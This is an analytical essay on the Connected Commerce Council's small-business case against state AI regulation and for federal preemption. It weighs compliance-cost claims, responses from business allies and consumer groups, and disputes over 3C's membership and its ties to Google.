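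Per-business figures come closer to supporting 3C's claim. ASBN, a small-business news outlet, quoted a supporter of a federal privacy law as saying that an owner in Bowling Green has to spend $16,000 to comply with "a California law". The supporter was discussing data privacy, so the figure can't simply be applied to AI rules. 3C's allies have also cited an estimate of $21,874 to $32,810 per business for a set of California rules, but it was made before California decided to narrow them. Even $16,000 would be a serious expense for a seven-person firm, but the overall burden depends on how many firms that size would have to pay it.

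The evidence on developers' prices is even thinner. In their letter against AB 1018, the owners argued that costly mandates would force toolmakers to raise prices, but they did not mention audits of small firms. 3C had made much the same argument about prices five days earlier in *California Small Business Owners Sound Alarm on Harmful Tech Policy Proposals* (2025). TechNet (2025), a technology trade group, likewise asserted that businesses "will be forced to raise prices".

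Some of the cost would surely reach customers, but the amount each one pays depends on how many share it. Suppose an outside audit costs a developer $100,000. A company with 20,000 customers could recover that by charging each $5, while a company with 100 customers would need $1,000 from each. So the argument is weak for tools from Google or Amazon and fairly strong for specialized software from a small vendor.

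The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group outside the business coalition, made a related argument about AB 412, that large companies can hire lawyers and compliance officers to handle such requirements, while small developers are more likely to shut down or sell their businesses. If that is right, heavy duties on developers could leave small businesses with fewer vendors and more dependent on the companies that have funded 3C.

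### A stronger case than 3C's

3C's example of AB 1018 would have been stronger if 3C had left out the audits. The July 2025 version of the bill put many everyday duties on deployers, regardless of how many people they screened. Before a decision, the business had to give each person a detailed written notice and, in most cases, a chance to opt out of the software. Within five days after the decision, it had to send a second notice and offer a way to correct errors and appeal. It also had to designate an employee to oversee compliance.

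Under AB 1018, a café that used software to sort 80 applications for one job would have had to send its applicants 160 notices. The software could probably have sent them, but the owner would have had to know about the rule and check that the vendor had followed it. A court could have imposed a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. A business coalition complained in CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) that the bill targeted "businesses of all sizes", and the complaint seems fair for these duties.

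Outside audit requirements also exist. New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of certain hiring software since 2023. 3C could have cited this rule, although it applies to a city rather than a state.

Exemptions help small firms less than they seem to, because each firm has to work out whether it qualifies. Colorado's exemption had several conditions besides the limit on staff size, and a ten-person business could have lost it by training an AI tool on its own past hiring records. A lawyer charges about the same to explain these conditions to a firm of ten as to a firm of ten thousand, so the cost per employee is far higher for the small firm.

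States also change their AI laws, which may be 3C's best argument. Between 2024 and 2026, Colorado passed an act, postponed it and replaced it before it took effect. A 60-person company that built a risk-management program for the original start date would have spent money preparing for a law that never applied, and would have done better to ignore it. If this happened in several states at once, small firms would have good reason to wait before using AI for anything a legislature might regulate.

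Colorado also shows that a state can respond to complaints about cost without action by Congress. *Colorado Act Legislation*, an account by the law firm Taft, says the new, lighter law came out of several years of negotiation between supporters of more regulation and people worried about "significant costs and burdens" on companies.

Preemption is not the only remedy, even if 3C is right about the burden. According to *AI Regulation*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's account of a discussion with business representatives, Crenshaw proposed a national privacy standard and also suggested that state rules could exempt small businesses. An exemption based only on headcount would spare the smallest firms most of the work of reading state laws, and states could adopt it without waiting for Congress. It would not lower the prices developers charge, and a firm just above the limit would still face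 every state's rules.

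## How allies and critics received the campaign

Hardly anyone seems to have responded directly to 3C's position on AI. Larger business groups made the same small-business argument using their own data, and many went further than 3C by endorsing the 2025 moratorium. Critics of preemption criticized those groups and Republicans in Congress. The critics who named 3C were writing about antitrust and privacy. Their findings are a reason to doubt that 3C speaks for small businesses, but they don't show whether it is right about AI laws.

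### Allies who backed the moratorium

The App Association supported the moratorium from the start. Its president, Morgan Reed, said in *Statement by ACT* (May 12, 2025) that the group was tracking more than 900 state AI bills that could "quash small business AI innovation". Reed thought governments should enforce existing law instead of singling out AI.

On June 9, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent Senate leaders a letter signed by more than 100 state and local business groups. The national signers included the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America, so support extended well beyond technology companies. The signers wrote that a patchwork of state laws would "hit hardest on small businesses" and warned that businesses in states without AI laws would also lose out, because developers would build one national product to satisfy the stricter states.

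The seven groups behind the June 27 letter (U.S. Black Chambers, 2025) speak more specifically for small firms and include the National Small Business Association, the U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Women's Business Owners. They called the ten-year moratorium a "temporary pause" and noted that states could still fund research and develop voluntary standards. In an account of the moratorium's defeat, Gundani (2025) writes that the Chamber and the National Small Business Association wanted national consistency for both courts and companies.

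3C asked for federal rules in place of state rules. These seven groups also wanted a comprehensive federal policy, but they were willing to suspend the state laws before anyone had written it. The Chamber and its cosigners wrote that Congress could use the ten years to adopt rules "as necessary", which leaves open the possibility that it would adopt none, a risk that 3C's request avoided.

Calls for a pause continued after the Senate vote. In January 2026, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity (2026) and its allies asked Congress for "a limited period of federal preemption" while lawmakers worked on a lasting framework. They objected that a few states could set standards for the whole country.

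### Whose figures the allies used

Neither the Chamber's coalition nor the seven groups cited 3C. Both cited a Chamber survey in which a quarter of small businesses gave legal or compliance concerns as a reason for not using AI. That figure comes from a report published in September 2024, more than a year before Colorado's act was due to take effect. Some of those owners may have been worried about copyright or customer data and unaware of any state AI law.

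A survey the Chamber ran in June 2025 became its main evidence. It covered 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees, according to TechInformed. Retail Dive reported that 65% were worried about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws "on privacy, AI and technology", up 14 percentage points from 2024. Crenshaw of the Chamber said the same 65% were concerned about "conflicting AI laws and regulations", but an owner worried only about privacy laws could have given the same answer. The survey is decent evidence that concern is widespread and growing, but it doesn't show how much the laws cost or how many of the worried owners are subject to an AI law.

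No outside group appears to have used 3C's AI figures in the preemption debate. In a July 2026 letter, the App Association, also known as ACT, drew on the Chamber's survey and its own research into what AI rules cost small firms (ACT, 2026). 3C hired its survey partners. It commissioned the Data Catalyst Institute to survey 4,000 business leaders for *New Study Finds Small Business Leaders Rely on Digital Tools and AI* (Connected Commerce Council, 2025) and used RXN, its marketing contractor, for the next survey.

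### Do states copy one another?

State privacy enforcers disputed the patchwork argument in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a June 23 letter to Senate leaders. The agency's director and six state attorneys general wrote that concerns about a patchwork were "overstated" because states build on one another's laws. California passed the first law on notifying people of data breaches in 2002, and every other state now has a similar one. Nearly 20 states have followed California's 2018 privacy act with their own. The enforcers called these privacy laws "remarkably consistent" and said regulators from seven states had formed a group to coordinate their work.

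Four days later, the seven small-business groups cited the same privacy laws to argue the opposite. They wrote that small firms already faced "substantial costs" from the differences between California's, Colorado's and Virginia's laws. They added that state AI bills often differ in their definitions, deadlines and enforcement methods.

Both sides could be partly right. If ten states copied the notice state's rule with small changes to the wording or timing, the furniture shop could send every applicant one notice that met the strictest version. That would cost far less than following ten separate procedures, but somebody would still have to read all ten laws to find the strictest version, and read them again whenever one changed. Privacy law is also an imperfect guide to AI law, because states have had less time to converge on AI rules. The enforcers' example of a comprehensive AI law was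 Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced.

The enforcers also objected that Congress rarely overrides state laws in a field where it has no law of its own. Federal health and financial privacy laws even let states add stronger protections. Americans for Prosperity replied in effect that preemption is a "well-established legal tool". That is true, but Congress usually pairs preemption with federal rules, so the objection applies much more to the moratorium than to the national framework that 3C requested.

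### Consumer protection and Big Tech

About 140 organizations, including consumer and civil rights groups, signed the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a May 19 letter to House leaders. They warned that a moratorium on state AI laws would block protections against discriminatory software, sexualized chatbot conversations with minors and nonconsensual deepfakes.

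The App Association argued that existing law already covers much of what state AI laws address. The consumer groups reasonably replied that regulators often can't enforce general laws without knowing how an AI system works. If a furniture shop's software marked down older applicants, those applicants could sue under ordinary discrimination law, but without a state rule requiring notice, they might never learn that software had ranked them. A federal notice requirement would solve that problem just as well, and the consumer groups said they wanted federal protections too. But they also wanted states to remain free to do more, which 3C's framework would prevent.

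The signers also disputed that regulation slows adoption, arguing that people would use AI more if they had reason to trust it, as happened with cars. 3C predicts that regulation will make small firms give up AI. Either effect is possible. The consumer groups offered historical analogies as evidence, while 3C offered a survey about hypothetical costs.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Consumer Federation of America calling the moratorium "a clear gift to Big Tech". The document's attacks on Republicans suggest that the committee's Democrats compiled it. Business leaders from Montana, Washington and Idaho argued instead, in westernmt.news' *Mountain West Leaders to Congress*, that state AI laws strengthen the largest companies and crush small competitors.

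Their argument resembles the Electronic Frontier Foundation's about AB 412 and is plausible for developers. But Google has lobbied against AI regulation in California, so it evidently doesn't expect to benefit from it. State rules may hurt large companies but hurt their small rivals more.

### State officials and the public

State officials mostly objected to losing their authority. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also objected that Congress would override state protections "with no federal safeguards to replace them".

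The National Conference of State Legislatures warned, without disputing 3C's claims about compliance costs, that the provision could disrupt "critical infrastructure investments in communities and small businesses", apparently because senators had tied the moratorium to broadband money. Cruz responded by making the money an optional program. Public Citizen, a consumer group, still thought states would face "an impossible choice" between broadband and protecting their residents.

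Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also opposed the moratorium, calling ten years "far too blunt an instrument" when there was no plan for federal rules.

In June 2026, a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the draft Great American AI Act, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. They opposed it even though its three-year preemption was shorter than earlier proposals and came with federal rules.

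The public seems to side with the states. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, conducted with YouGov, found that voters opposed adding AI preemption to the annual defense bill by three to one. The institute campaigns against preemption, and some respondents may have disliked the use of a defense bill more than the policy itself. The result doesn't contradict the Chamber's survey of business owners, because the poll covered voters in general and an owner can worry about conflicting state laws without wanting Congress to block them.

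### Small-business groups on the other side

Organized small-business opposition to AI preemption is hard to find. Two groups that arguably speak for smaller firms, the American Sustainable Business Council and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, signed the consumer groups' letter in May 2025. The institute is an anti-monopoly organization that rallies small businesses to support regulating large technology companies. But the letter was about harm to the public and did not discuss what state AI laws cost small employers.

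Neither Small Business Majority nor Main Street Alliance signed the May 2025 letter, and neither appears to have taken a public position on AI preemption since. They would be more natural opponents because both supported the antitrust bills that 3C fought in 2022. The digital rights group Fight for the Future (2022) called them "*actual* small business advocates" in a statement attacking 3C.

Small Business Majority's polling is about market power. *Small businesses seek a level playing field and chance to compete fairly* (2022), based on its survey of 500 small businesses, criticizes "underregulated technology platforms". Its *Voice of Main Street Small Businesses Strained by Rising Costs* (2026) reports that small businesses support anti-monopoly regulation. These results are evidence that small firms don't always side with large technology companies. They don't show what owners think about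 AI preemption, because an owner who wants Congress to rein in Amazon might also want a single set of AI rules.

### The membership dispute

The first prominent attack on 3C came in July 2019, when the watchdog Campaign for Accountability released the report *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries*. Its announcement, *CfA Releases New Report Showing Connected Commerce Council is Big Tech's Latest* (2019), called 3C an apparent "Astroturf-style front group", one that imitates a grassroots movement on behalf of its funders. The watchdog pointed to 3C's corporate partners and to staff who had worked with large technology companies. Campaign for Accountability's director, Daniel Stevens, said 3C's real goal was to undermine regulation by arguing that "Big Tech is good for small business".

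Fortune (2016) reported that Campaign for Accountability refused to name its own donors, although Oracle, a rival of Google, confirmed that it was one of many contributors to the group's Google project. This is a reason to be wary of the group's conclusions about motive, but it matters less for the facts about 3C's partners, which 3C itself had published.

In March 2022, when 3C was fighting antitrust bills, Politico tested 3C's claim to represent small businesses. It contacted 70 of the roughly 5,000 businesses in 3C's membership directory, and 61 said they were not members. One owner, Katherine Watier Ong, remembered signing up for what looked like a webinar and was unhappy to find her name attached to 3C's policies.

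Retzlaff replied that everyone listed had agreed to terms under which 3C would put their business in a directory. "3C membership is free and the barrier is very low", he said, and signing up for free business tools could be enough to join. He put the membership at about 16,000. 3C had taken the directory down after Politico began calling. Retzlaff said this was partly because the directory needed updating.

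His explanation may account for the listings, but if people can become members by filling in a form for free tools, the membership count is very weak evidence of how many support 3C's policies. Politico didn't explain how it chose the 70 businesses, so the share of 61 out of 70 may not hold for the whole directory, but the count would be a poor measure of support even if the share were much lower.

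3C has real supporters. It put Politico in touch with Alan Meyer, an Illinois popcorn shop owner who had joined a lobbying trip to Washington in 2019. Meyer regretted that Google and Amazon funded 3C but said small businesses couldn't pay for advocacy themselves. Even Techdirt's scathing commentary *Amazon, Google Busted Faking Small Business Opposition To Antitrust Reform* acknowledged that some small firms might have genuine concerns about antitrust reform.

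Retzlaff also asked whether anyone in Congress would consult small businesses about antitrust bills without groups like 3C. On AI, at least, the June 2025 letters show that many other organizations were making the small-business case to lawmakers.

The Politico story is a reason to look for named owners who have endorsed a specific position, though it doesn't show that 3C's AI supporters are fake. Twenty-one owners signed 3C's letter against California's AB 1018. Their signatures are better evidence of support than a directory of thousands, but 21 people are too few to represent small businesses generally.

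### The AB 566 petition

In September 2025, The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* reported that Google had emailed small business owners that April, asking them to sign a petition carrying 3C's name against California's AB 566. The bill would require web browsers to let users automatically tell websites not to share their personal information. Google, which makes the Chrome browser, had taken no public position on the bill.

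Google had told recipients of its email that the bill would make it harder for them to reach customers with online ads. Navah Hopkins, a Rhode Island business owner who received the email, called it "intentionally misleading". Bianca Blomquist, California director of Small Business Majority, had received a similar email about an earlier bill. She said owners often take sides on a bill without understanding it.

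3C declined to answer The Markup's questions. Its spokesperson, Jennifer Hodgkins, said owners were "deeply concerned" about advertising and finding customers, and referred the reporters to 3C's letters and press releases. Retzlaff had told lawmakers that the bill was a "sweeping experiment" that would jeopardize small firms. At a 3C press conference, Michelle Mak, who owns a baby products store, worried that a customer who wanted to stop one kind of email might also end up opting out of discounts.

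The petition shows that Google used its mailing list to gather signatures for a 3C campaign that served Google's interests. It doesn't show that Google wrote 3C's position or that the owners who signed were insincere. The signatures may not have reached the bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who said his office had received none from small business owners. Google reported no payments to 3C for lobbying in California, but it reported paying the California Chamber of Commerce almost $100,000 that year.

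The Connected Commerce Council's (3C's) campaign against AB 566, a privacy bill, overlapped with its work on AI. At its August 20, 2025 event, 3C had Mak and shoe-store owner Jerick Sobie speak against both AB 566 and AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions. Google had an interest in both bills because it makes a browser and develops AI. But The Markup did not report any Google email about AB 1018, and there is no public evidence that Google recruited the owners who signed 3C's letter against that bill.
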